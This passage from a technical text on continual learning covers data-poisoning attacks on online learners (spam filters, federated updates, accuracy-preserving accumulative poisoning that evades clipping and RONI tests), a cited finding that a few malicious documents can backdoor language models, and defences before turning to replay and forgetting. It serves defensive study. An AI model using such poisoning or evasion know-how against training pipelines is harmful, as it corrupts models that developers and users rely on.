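The model ends up a quarter of the way to the target with C = 3 and halfway with C = 1.

Accuracy follows a different curve. Suppose the target reverses every correct answer, so its weights are the correct ones with their signs flipped. The model's weights then settle at (1 − 2d) times the correct weights. At d = 0.49, each score is only 2% of its proper size but still has the right sign, so accuracy is 100%. As C passes 1, every sign flips, and accuracy is zero at d = 0.51.

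Margiotta and colleagues also found a sharp fall beyond a critical strength when they trained four kinds of model on real images of either the digits 1 and 7 or cats and dogs. In the two largest networks, they trained only the last layer. The result suggests that a developer should track the size of a classifier's scores as well as its accuracy. In the linear example, the scores have already halved at d = 0.25, while accuracy is still perfect.

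Small batches made the learner easier to move. If the attacker has to use one strength of alteration for a whole batch of P examples, and plans only one step ahead, the average result for the linear model is

d = 1 / (1 + C × P/(P + 2))

With C = 1, d is close to 0.5 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of 10 and 0.75 for single examples. An attacker who handles one example at a time can make large changes where they have the most effect. With a large batch, the attacker has to choose a strength that suits the average example.

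Large batches are not reliable protection, however, because d is 0.75 at every batch size when the attacker can set the strength separately for each label. Mixing in data that the attacker cannot reach is more dependable. If the attacker can alter only a fraction ρ of each large batch and does not adjust for the clean data, d falls to about 1/(1 + C/ρ). With C = 1 and ρ = 10%, the model moves about 9% of the way to the target, compared with 50% when the attacker controls the whole batch.

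### Steady accuracy before a single bad step

A model can also become fragile while its accuracy hardly changes. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) simulated federated learning, in which many devices compute updates from their own data and a server combines them. An image classifier's accuracy fell only from 83.38% to 82.09% over 1,000 altered updates, but one more update, computed from an ordinary batch, cut it to 27.66%. Without the altered updates beforehand, a single harmful batch reduced accuracy only to 72.07%.

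The altered updates preserved the model's current accuracy but made it unusually sensitive to a later step. The simulated attacker had detailed knowledge of the model's state. When Pang and colleagues instead simulated ordinary online learning with barely visible changes to the training images, accuracy fell by at most about 12 percentage points in one step. The larger figure therefore applies to systems that accept updates computed elsewhere, which many developers do not run.

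Still, the experiment shows that the usual monitoring, which tracks accuracy on a held-out set, can't predict how the model will respond to the next batch because it measures only the current weights. If a developer updates the live model directly, this monitoring can detect damage only after it has happened. A developer can avoid this by applying each update to a copy and testing the copy before releasing it to users.

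Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, also helps. In the federated simulation, accuracy after the damaging step was 69.54% with a limit ten times tighter and 80.98% with a limit a hundred times tighter. But clipping also slowed ordinary learning.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, object that clipping treats clean and harmful data alike, and that harmful updates can be small enough to avoid being clipped. They compare the outputs of the current model and an older checkpoint on each new example. In their image experiments, the two outputs differed more for harmful examples than for clean ones, and the difference was easier to detect with older checkpoints. They attribute this to the attacker fitting the data to the current model, so that it affects an earlier one differently. The check requires the developer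 to keep an old checkpoint and run it on every new example.

### Why a small share can be enough

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) depends on ordinary data pulling the average back. A neural network can learn a response to inputs that resemble almost no ordinary data, which leaves little to counteract that response. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a near-constant number of malicious documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of different sizes, even as those documents become a smaller share of the training data.

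That finding is consistent with Kloft and Laskov, whose detector has one average that every input affects. But it means a sender's share of the whole dataset can be the wrong number to limit. If 50 documents cover an obscure subject and 45 come from one sender, that sender supplies 90% of the evidence on the subject, even in a collection of a billion documents.

The share also depends on the period over which the developer measures it. The 1,000 altered updates in Pang and colleagues' federated experiment made up less than 5% of the model's training up to that point, but they were the most recent updates. Under any rule that favours recent data, the developer should measure shares over the effective window.

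Finally, a cap's effectiveness depends on the unit it counts. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words indicate spam. The hostile messages were correctly labeled as spam but contained many ordinary words, which the filter then began to treat as signs of spam. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail, or about 87% of the total. A cap on the number of messages would have missed this. A language model trains on every token (a word or piece of a word), so its cap should count tokens.

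### Caps, records and robust averages

Capping each source's share of the data directly limits ν. In the detector, a source held to 1% of the data can shift the average by about 0.01 radii. One person with ten accounts could supply 10% and shift it by 0.11, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Developers can group accounts that share a payment method, a network or near-identical text, but a university whose students all use one network may then count as a single source. A cap also reduces the influence of honest people who contribute a lot, including those who know the most about a subject.

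Provenance checks record where an item came from, when it arrived and whether anyone has changed it since. They make it harder to impersonate a trusted source. They also let the developer find everything from a source that later turns out to be hostile, although removing its effect on the weights requires retraining or restoring an earlier checkpoint. They don't evaluate content. The messages in the spam experiment had accurate labels and would have passed a check of their origin. Strict checks also exclude anonymous contributors and require the developer to store personal information.

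Robust averages limit the effect of extreme values, whoever sent them. A sender who supplies 5% of the values can move the mean as far as they like by making those values enormous. The same values move the median only from the 50th percentile of the ordinary values to about the 52.6th, since 0.5/0.95 = 0.526. The median gives some protection until the sender controls half the data. However, it can differ greatly from the mean even when no one has manipulated the data. For card payments, it can be far below the mean because a few large payments account for much of the money. Robust methods in general tend to discount rare but genuine cases.

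Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared a standard detector of unusual network traffic with a robust version. They performed similarly on clean data. With 10% contamination, the standard detector became much worse and the robust one only slightly worse. In another test, Nelson increased the contamination each week as the standard detector retrained. Slower increases took many more weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one can miss such a change because each step is small.

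### Waiting, and rejecting data that does harm

A delay before training gives the developer time to examine new data, but without some examination it only postpones the damage from a burst. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. During that time, the burst may also end, or users may report the accounts behind it.

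Waiting makes the model less current, and the drift model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the added error. The best decay factor there was 0.99, with a squared error of 0.01. If every data point waits 100 steps, the true value drifts further in the meantime, which adds 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 and doubles the squared error. A day's wait may add almost no error if the data drifts slowly, but for news or fraud it could remove much of the reason for updating.

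Nelson and colleagues proposed a more direct test, Reject On Negative Impact, which measures how training on a candidate message affects a filter. The test draws 20 training messages and 50 held-out messages from the existing mail, then trains one filter with the candidate and one without it. It runs five such trials and rejects the candidate if adding it caused significantly more errors on average. The training set is deliberately small because one message among 10,000 would usually have too small an effect to measure.

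In a preliminary experiment with 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of hostile message, the test caught every hostile message and rejected none of the ordinary spam. Each hostile message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the largest reduction from ordinary spam was 4.4. The experiment was small, however, and the rejection threshold might need adjusting for other mail.

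The test failed against messages designed to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. A held-out set can reveal harm only to the kinds of input it contains. These messages barely affected how the filter classified the held-out mail, so the test couldn't distinguish them from ordinary spam. Yet they changed the filter's decision on 60% of the target emails when the sender had guessed only 30% of the words in each. Data of the kind Pang and colleagues studied could also pass the test, because it is designed to have little early effect on accuracy.

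Training a pair of large neural networks for every item also takes far too much compute. A developer could instead test whole batches, or all the data from one source, but would then reject good items along with bad ones.

Concept drift can make the test reject correct data. If last year's correct answer is now wrong, new data with the right answer will worsen the score on last year's held-out set. The developer therefore has to keep adding recent, independently checked examples to the held-out set. Taking them straight from the incoming stream would let a burst influence the test as well as the model. It also helps to keep rejected data and have people check a sample of it. If most of the sample proves genuine, the held-out set is probably out of date.

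## Training on new data without erasing the old

Training only on new data can erase what a model learned earlier, even when the new data is genuine and useful. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Replay is simple and often works well, so it is normally the first method to try. The alternatives mainly suit developers who can't keep the old data, or who want to change only a small part of the model.

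### Why a small share of old data can be enough

In the two-weight model, alternating between the old and new cases led to (3, −1), which fits both. The old case doesn't need half of the training for this to happen. If it makes up a share s of each large batch, the average loss is

s(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + (1 − s)(w₁ − 3)²

As long as both cases are present, this is zero only at (3, −1), so the share affects only how fast training reaches that point. With a learning rate of 0.25, the remaining error eventually halves every 7 steps when s is 50%, every 29 steps for 5%, and every 140 steps for 1%.

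Large models have so many weights that some setting of them often fits both old and new data fairly well, and replaying a little old data can then prevent much of the forgetting. Replay does harm if the old answers have become wrong. For example, replaying last year's price list teaches a shop's model outdated prices, so developers have to remove or correct stored examples as they go out of date.

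### Which examples to keep

A developer with room for only k examples can use reservoir sampling to keep a random sample of a stream whose length isn't known in advance.

1. Store the first k examples.
2. When a later example arrives, as number n in the stream, draw a random whole number j from 1 to n.
3. If j is at most k, put the new example in slot j and delete the one that was there. Otherwise, discard the new example.

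After n examples, each one has the same chance, k/n, of being in the reservoir. The newest example enters with probability k/n. It overwrites any particular stored example with probability 1/n, which lowers each older example's chance of being in the reservoir from k/(n−1) to k/n.

A reservoir therefore ignores age, as the running mean does. Suppose it has 1,000 slots and the last 1,000 of 100,000 examples arrive in a burst. The reservoir will hold about 10 of them, while a buffer of the latest 1,000 examples would hold only those. However, rare material gets few slots, and a category that makes up one example in 5,000 will usually be missing from the reservoir. Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate reservoir for each category or month. A harmful example in a small reservoir may also enter training many times, so developers should screen examples before storing them.

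More elaborate rules favour examples that are varied, uncertain or typical of their class, but their gains over random choice seem to be small. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) adapted a model that predicts airflow around cars to a new task, then tested it on the original one. Keeping 10% of the old cases reduced errors by 16% to 21% compared with no replay, and keeping all of them reduced errors by 36% to 42%. At the 10% level, choosing varied cases instead of random ones added only 1 to 2 percentage points to that reduction. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) compared three replay methods for recognising objects from indoor drones. One was consistently ahead when the buffer held 5% or 10% of the old data, but all three performed about the same at 25% to 50%. If storage is cheap, enlarging the buffer is therefore a better first step than refining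 the selection rule.

The percentage of old data kept can differ greatly from the percentage of training data that is old. In the airflow study, half the old cases came to 166, while there were only 31 new cases. Keeping just 10% of the old cases would still leave about 33, roughly as many as the new ones.

If privacy rules forbid keeping old examples, a second model can generate imitations of them. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) tested this method, called generative replay, on data from 95 entities in energy systems. The part of the system that reconstructs its own inputs came close to the accuracy of one trained on the full dataset. Replaying randomly chosen real examples also worked well. However, the settings that best preserved this part of the system did not always give the best forecasts, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasting. The generator also takes computation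 to train and must itself avoid forgetting. As *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out, such methods shift the burden between storage, model size and computation without removing it.

### How much old data to mix in

The best-known measurements for language models come from Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English text collection, then continued training it on either 300 billion tokens of another English collection or 200 billion tokens of German. Tokens replayed from the Pile replaced new ones, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

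The table gives the final loss on held-out text. Before the second phase, the loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Share of old data | Pile, after new English | New English | Pile, after German | German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
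| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Training from scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Training on German alone raised the Pile loss by 1.39. This loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, so the typical probability fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. Replacing 1% of the German with old text removed about half of the increase and raised the German loss by only 0.01. Training on the new English data raised the Pile loss much less, and replacing 1% of that data with old text removed about two-thirds of the increase.

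The benefit of replaying old text shrinks as its share of the training data grows. Going from 25% to 50% in the German runs lowered the Pile loss by 0.09 but raised the German loss by 0.06. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% for the similar data and 25% for the German. The average loss on old and new text was then within 0.02 of training from scratch for the similar data and equal to it for the German, with half the computation or less. A 10-billion-parameter model trained this way on the two English datasets also matched training from scratch.

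They recommend comparing several replay shares in short trial runs, because the differences show up early. A developer should track the loss on old held-out text, on new text and on the stored examples. The replay share should be raised if the loss on old held-out text rises, and lowered if progress on new text is slow. If the loss falls on the stored examples but rises on other old text, the buffer is too small and the model is memorising it.

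These experiments involved one large update, but a model that has to stay current needs many. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of updates with 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on the first month and then updated them with each later month in turn. Each of the longer runs used 440 billion tokens in total. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of data, using 1.16 trillion tokens across all seven.

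The next table shows each method's loss minus the loss of a model trained from scratch on data from all the months. Lower is better, and the last three columns show results on text from around the time of each update.

| Training method | Older months | Current month | PyTorch documentation | NumPy documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | −0.002 | 0.070 |
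| Half old data | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Half old data, with a falling peak learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.119 | 0.038 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.008 |

Drawing half of the data in each update evenly from earlier months removed most of the forgetting. Giving every month an equal share may be reasonable after three updates, but not after a hundred. It worked poorly for current text because new data made up less than 1% of the last update.

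No single share of replayed data suits every subject, as the documentation columns show. Replay helped the model keep its knowledge of NumPy, a software library from 1995 that features heavily in old web pages. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying earlier pages took up training that could have covered it. Li and colleagues similarly found that replay helped with mathematics questions but hurt with general programming questions. A developer could therefore replay more for subjects that change slowly and less for those that change fast.

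### Restarting the learning rate

Most training runs end with a low learning rate, which has to rise again for the model to learn much from a large update. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate to its original peak over the first 1% of the new run, then gradually lowered it to a tenth of that peak. The model learned the new data better this way than with any constant rate they tried. Staying at the low final rate caused the least forgetting, but the model learned less from the new German text. A higher peak increased both learning and forgetting.

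The learning rate should increase gradually, because jumping straight to the peak made the loss spike temporarily. Increases lasting between 0.5% and 2% of the run gave similar results after 50 billion tokens.

Small, frequent updates need a much lower peak learning rate. In Li and colleagues' longer runs, where each monthly update had only about 3 billion tokens, the best fixed peak was a thirtieth of the one used at the start. Lowering the peak further with each update reduced the loss on older months from 0.082 to 0.058 without any replay, but slightly increased the loss on the current month. Copying the settings of a large published run into a nightly update is therefore likely to cause needless forgetting.

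### When to replay

The simplest schedule puts some old data in every batch, as in the web-page experiments. Another option is to pause the new data at intervals and train on stored examples. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FOREVER* that counting training steps is a poor way to set those intervals because the same number of steps can change a model a little or a lot.

One replay method adds up the distance that the weights move at each step, and counts the distance covered in the first 24 steps of a task as one "day". It replays old data after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 of these days, a schedule borrowed from research on human memory. During replay, it also penalises distance from the weights at the end of the previous task, more strongly if the model has been changing fast.

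Feng and colleagues stored 2% of each task's data and compared methods on three sequences of language tasks. The table gives the average score over all tasks at the end, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Method | 5 classification tasks | 15 tasks | 15 generation tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 65.1 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
| VBM | 71.5 | 68.1 | 41.3 |
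| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Training on all tasks together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

Replay at fixed intervals closed about two-thirds of the average gap between training with no protection against forgetting and joint training. VBM, an earlier method, also spaced replay on a schedule modeled on human memory, but measured the spacing in training steps. Measuring it by distance instead added at most about one point, because other differences between the two methods may explain some of the gain. Using replay at all therefore mattered far more than timing it by distance.

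The distance the weights have moved is also an imperfect sign of how much the model has forgotten. In the two-weight model, the weights that fit both cases are farther from the starting point than the weights that double the old prediction. FOREVER also restarts its count at the beginning of each task, but a continuous stream isn't divided into tasks. A more direct rule would replay old data whenever the loss on old held-out examples exceeds a set limit. This requires frequent testing, but a developer needs most of those tests anyway.

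### Penalising changes to important weights

A developer without old data can try to keep the weights that mattered for it close to their earlier values. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises

loss on new data + (β/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, β is the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old predictions are to weight i. The program computes Fᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, from squared gradients after the old training, and can then delete the old data.

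In the two-weight model, the old case depends equally on both weights, and F is 2 for each. With β = 1, the total to minimise is

(w₁ − 3)² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²

The new case pulls w₁ towards 3 and the penalty pulls it back towards 1, so it stops at 2. Nothing moves w₂ away from 1. Training ends at (2, 1), where the model predicts 2 instead of 3 for the new case and 3 instead of 2 for the old case.

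Changing β only shifts error between the old case and the new one. The error is 2β/(1+β) on the new case and 2/(1+β) on the old one, so the total is always 2, even though weights of (3, −1) would remove the error completely.

This happens because EWC treats each weight separately. The old prediction stays correct if w₁ rises by 2 and w₂ falls by 2, but EWC penalizes both changes. The exact old loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which includes a term for the weights changing together. Keeping all such terms would solve the problem here, but a model with a billion weights would have about half a quintillion of them, one for each pair of weights.

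Stored examples can do the same job with far fewer resources. *Drift-Conditioned Structural Replay for Continual Cardiac Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) describes Gradient Episodic Memory, a method that adjusts each training step so that the loss on stored examples does not rise. In the two-weight model, small steps of this kind would raise w₁ and lower w₂ by about the same amount, until the weights were near (3, −1). However, this method also needs old data.

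EWC reduced forgetting in both language-model comparisons, but less than replay did. In Li and colleagues' longer runs, it lowered the loss on older months from 0.082 to 0.055 and raised the loss on the current month from −0.011 to 0.011. Half replay did better on both, at 0.007. In Feng and colleagues' tests, EWC scored 51.0, 44.8 and 32.9 on the three sequences, lower than fixed-interval replay on each.

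The method stores two extra numbers per weight. For 3 billion weights at four bytes per number, that is 24 gigabytes. When the method fails, the model typically learns the new data poorly and still loses old ability at every value of β, as in the example. More tuning is then unlikely to help, and the developer should look for old or similar examples instead.

### Matching the old model's outputs

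Distillation trains one model to match the outputs of another, called the teacher. In continual learning, the teacher can be a checkpoint from before the update. Learning without Forgetting, an early method of this kind, runs the teacher on the new inputs and penalises the updated model for giving different outputs.

Suppose the two-weight model learns the new case in this way, with the target and the teacher counted equally. The target is 3 and the teacher predicts 1, so w₁ again stops at 2 and w₂ stays at 1. The teacher predicts the old case correctly, but its output for the new case doesn't show what that prediction is. In Li and colleagues' longer runs, Learning without Forgetting and training on new data alone had the same average loss on older months, 0.082. Li and colleagues chose the settings using only the first ten months, so a stronger penalty might have had more effect later.

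Distillation is more useful on inputs that resemble the old data. The teacher returns 2 for the input (1, 1), and training on that pair along with the new case leads to the weights (3, −1). The inputs don't need labels, so public text on the same subjects can replace private records. If the developer is allowed to keep some old examples, Dark Experience Replay stores each one with the old model's logits, the raw scores a classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Logits hold more information than the label, such as which wrong answers were nearly right.

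*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combined distillation with replay in a language model trained on several domains over five stages. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. Without replay, the model finished 6.16 points below one trained on all domains together. Replay recovered 3.80 to 6.09 of those points, depending on how much was used. A 70-step recovery stage after the last domain did about as well as the largest amount of replay, but it needed saved checkpoints. The best method may therefore depend on whether a developer can more easily keep old prompts or old checkpoints.

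Running a teacher of the same size adds roughly a third to the computation, because it produces outputs but no gradients. The updated model also learns the teacher's mistakes. If corrections in the new data take unusually long to appear in the model's answers, the teacher may be the cause, and the developer should leave the corrected subjects out of the distillation.

### Changing only a small part of the model

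Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the model uses W + BA, where B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Training then changes 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. If an update goes wrong, the developer can remove the adapter and restore the original model exactly.

LoRA is therefore an easy safeguard to add, but it doesn't prevent forgetting while the adapter is in use. Every method in Feng and colleagues' comparison used LoRA, including the one with no added protection against forgetting, which scored 8.2 on the generation tasks. A small number of trained weights can still change the output for almost any input. O-LoRA, which keeps each new adapter's changes at right angles to earlier ones, scored 23.7 without storing old examples. Replay at fixed intervals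 scored 34.7.

Training a separate adapter for each task avoids interference between tasks, but the system must then choose the right adapter for each input. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) judge that such modular methods need little compute to train, take more storage with each task, and add a small delay at every use. Modular methods suit a company with ten separate clients better than a general assistant whose users mix subjects in one conversation.

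Adapters also limit how much a model can learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained language models on programming and mathematics. The models generally learned more of the new subject with full fine-tuning but kept more of their other abilities with LoRA.

Sparse updates are meant to avoid this trade-off by changing only the weights that the new data uses and the old data mostly doesn't. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues worked with a model that uses only a few slots from a large memory table for each token. They updated only the slots that the new facts activated much more than ordinary text did. This method learned the new facts about as well as LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the model's score on an older question-answering test fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning.

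This is a much better trade-off than the other methods offered, at least for isolated facts. But it requires a model with such a memory, and new facts that use different slots from old ones. It would fail in the two-weight model, because the old case also needs the only weight that the new case uses. It may therefore work less well for a change in style or reasoning, which is likely to affect weights that many inputs share.

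### A test in Bosch's factories

Manufacturers often can't keep all their machine data because there is too much of it or their rules forbid it. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of replay for this situation at the engineering company Bosch. The method, ReCL, reconstructs old training examples from the model's weights.

The two-weight model shows how that is possible. If its weights start at (0, 0) and it trains only on the old case, they move in the direction of the input (1, 1) and stop at (1, 1). The final weights therefore give the direction of the input. The model predicts 2 for (1, 1), so this input and prediction can serve as a replay example even if the original record is gone.

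Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) described the procedure for neural networks in an earlier version of the work. The procedure starts from random inputs, adjusts them until a weighted sum of the network's gradients on those inputs comes close to the network's weights, and then adds the reconstructed examples to the new training data. The theory covers networks without certain common components, such as bias terms, and assumes that training has largely converged.

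The researchers applied ReCL to predictive maintenance at Bosch, forecasting when a machine will need attention. They used data from a high-volume precision-machining process and then streaming data from machines. They report large gains from adding ReCL to existing continual-learning methods, compared with using those methods alone. This is useful evidence because most tests of such methods use standard image collections with artificial changes between tasks. Ordinary replay is still preferable where a company can keep a sample of its data, since real examples are easier to obtain and more accurate than reconstructed ones.

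Reconstruction also affects privacy, because deleting the original files doesn't fully delete the data if a program can recover training examples from the weights. A company that chose ReCL because of a rule against keeping records would have to check whether the rule also covers reconstructed records.

### When to retrain from scratch

For a small model, retraining on all the relevant data may take minutes, and the developer can then weight each example as they like without worrying about the order of training. For a large model, the choice between retraining and continuing from the previous version depends partly on the number of updates. Suppose each update adds as much new data as the original training set. Retraining takes one unit of compute for the first version, two for the second and so on, or 55 units for ten versions. Continuing from the previous version, with replayed old data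 making up half of each update's training data, takes one unit for the first version and two for each of the others, or 19 in total. For just two versions, both approaches take 3 units, so there is little reason to continue from the old model.

Retraining can also give a better model. Li and colleagues found no continual method that beat it on every test. Their retrained models were clearly better on NumPy documentation, and the final one scored 50.6% on a set of 22 general tests, compared with 50.1% for the best continual method in the longer runs. Another run, which started from the May 2013 model and trained on all the later months mixed together, scored 49.9%. Mixing the months removed the effect of their order, so some of the gap may come from starting with an old model. These differences are small, and using over 60% less computation will often matter more.

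Some changes leave little choice but to retrain a model from scratch. If a court orders a company to remove someone's data, further training may only hide the data's effects, so the company has to retrain without it. The same is true if the company discovers that some of its data came from a hostile source. A new tokenizer or network design also makes it hard to reuse old weights.

Many developers can combine the two approaches by updating with replay between occasional full retraining runs. They then need to keep the old data, or a large sample of it, even if each update uses only a small part. A developer who deletes the old data to save storage can't retrain on it if later updates go wrong.

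## Correcting a classifier that over-predicts the newest classes

A classifier that learns its classes in groups usually picks the newest ones too often, even with replay. For example, a shop's image classifier might start with 20 kinds of product and learn 20 more each season. When a customer uploads a photo, the model has to choose among all the kinds it has learned, without being told in which season it learned the right one. This setting is called class-incremental learning.

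Task-recency bias is a classifier's tendency to assign inputs to the most recently learned classes. Developers can often reduce it with little computation, because a model that rarely predicts the old classes may still recognise them.

### How the bias arises

The last layer of a typical classifier holds a separate set of weights for each class. It multiplies these by the features that the earlier layers computed from the image, and the sum is the class's logit. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and its gradient for each logit is

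- probability − 1 for the correct class
- probability for every other class

Each training example raises the logit of its own class and lowers the logits of all the others. If the new data contains no examples of an old class, training only lowers that class's logit.

Replay reduces this imbalance but rarely removes it. CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, has 100 classes with 500 training images each. Suppose a model learns the classes in five groups of 20 and can store 2,000 images from earlier groups. While it learns the last group, each new class has 500 images and each old class has 25. For an old class, 479 images push its logit down for every one that pushes it up, compared with 23 for a new class. *Dynamic Residual Classifier for Class Incremental Learning* (Chen and Chang, 2023) points out that the imbalance gets worse with each group because more classes share the same memory.

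The effect shows up in the norm, or length, of each class's weight vector. *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) found that, in this five-group setting, the norms were roughly equal after training on the first group. After each later group, the new classes had much larger norms than the old ones, which tends to give the new classes higher logits.

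Freezing the old classes' weights in the last layer does not by itself correct the bias toward new classes. In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a model on ten groups of ten classes without storing any old images. Freezing those weights raised the final accuracy only from 7.9% to 10.1%, about the same as the 10% a model would score if it classified the last group perfectly and got everything else wrong. The new logits can still grow past the old ones, and changes in the earlier layers alter the features that the old weights depend on.

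### Diagnosing the bias

The most direct check for over-predicting new classes is a confusion matrix by task, which counts how often the model assigns images from one task to another. Zhao and colleagues tested a model, trained with replay and distillation, on 8,000 images from old classes and 2,000 from new ones. Of the old-class images, it classified 2,674 correctly, assigned 1,012 to the wrong old class, and assigned 4,314 to a new class. It misclassified only 383 of the new-class images. The new classes made up a fifth of the test set but received at least 59% of the predictions.

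This check needs a test set with known class proportions. If most predictions on live traffic are for new products, customers may simply be uploading more photos of them.

Comparing the average weight norms of old and new classes is even easier, since it requires no images. It can suggest a cause, but it doesn't measure how many errors the bias produces.

A third check restricts the model's choice to the group of classes that contains the right answer. Suppose an image from an old class gets a logit of 4.0 for the correct class, 3.1 for another class in the same group, and 4.5 for a new class. The model is right when restricted to the group and wrong when choosing among all classes, so the only problem is that the new class outscored the correct one. If the other class in the group had scored 4.2, the model would have been wrong in both cases, and lowering the new classes' logits would not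 help.

Masana and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy after ten groups, without stored images.

| Training method | Choice restricted to the right group | Choice among all 100 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 38.3% | 10.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 56.7% | 13.1% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 76.6% | 30.2% |

Random guessing within a group of ten classes would give 10% accuracy, and accuracy on the first group was about 81% just after training. The model trained only on new data had therefore lost much of its ability to distinguish classes within a group. Learning without Forgetting preserved most of that ability, but the model was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time when choosing among all the classes.

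The gap between the two columns overstates what a correction can recover, partly because choosing among ten classes is easier than among 100, even for an unbiased model. The model may also never have learned to tell apart classes from different groups. If it learned cats and trucks in one group and dogs and planes in another, it never had to distinguish a cat from a dog. Masana and colleagues call this inter-task confusion.

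In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran a more precise test by freezing every layer except the last and retraining that layer on all the old and new CIFAR-100 data. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 60.9%. In a similar experiment, Zhao and colleagues reached 70.1% by training a whole network on all the classes together. Roughly two-thirds of the lost accuracy therefore came from the last layer. A developer who has kept all the old data can fix the classifier the same way, because retraining one layer takes little compute.

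### Rescaling the new logits

Wu and colleagues' own method, bias correction (BiC), needs only a small sample of old data. It leaves the old classes' logits alone and changes those of the new classes to

corrected logit = a × logit + b

The same a and b apply to every new class. In the earlier example, the correct old class has a logit of 4.0 and a new class has a logit of 4.5. With a = 0.8 and b = 0, the new class's logit falls to 3.6 and the model gives the right answer.

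The correction also makes the model misclassify any image that has the same two logits but does belong to the new class. The values of a and b therefore have to suit many images at once. BiC fits them in three steps.

1. Set aside a few images from each class, with the same number for every class.
2. Train the network on the remaining new and stored images.
3. Freeze the network and choose the a and b that give the lowest cross-entropy on the images set aside.

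The validation images have to stay out of the main training because a network can fit its few stored images so closely that it would seem less biased on them than on unseen images of the same classes.

With CIFAR-100 split into five groups, BiC raised the final accuracy from 40.3% to 56.7%. Retraining the last layer on all the data gave 60.9%. Setting aside a tenth of the stored images worked best, while setting aside four-tenths lowered accuracy to 51.2% because fewer old images were left for training. BiC also beat the best earlier method by an average of 11.1 percentage points on 1,000 ImageNet classes and by 13.2 points on 10,000 celebrities' faces. On CIFAR-100, it did about as well as earlier methods.

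Wu and colleagues used balanced validation sets. The balance matters because, at the best value of b, the average total probability that the model assigns to the new classes equals their share of the validation images. In a balanced set with 80 old and 20 new classes, that share is 20%. A random tenth of the training data would instead contain about 200 old images and 1,000 new ones. Fitting to that set would give the new classes an average total probability of 83%, preserving the bias that the correction was meant to remove.

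If the corrected probabilities are accurate for balanced data, fitting on the unbalanced set raises b by ln 20, or about 3.0, because each new class is 20 times as common there as each old one. In the example, the new class's logit would be 6.6 instead of 3.6, above the old class's 4.0. A set with too few new images causes the opposite error. If a developer knows that some classes will be more common in use, the validation set should match those proportions.

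Even a balanced validation set can be too small. Masana and colleagues found that BiC tended to overcorrect towards old classes, and they suspect the small validation set was the cause. In Chen and Chang's comparison on 100 ImageNet classes, BiC's final accuracy was 67.1% with five groups and 41.7% with 20. With 20 groups and 2,000 stored images, each old class has about 21 images by the end. If a tenth of these go to validation, the balanced set has about two images per class. The five new classes then have about ten validation images in total, which is very little data for choosing a and b.

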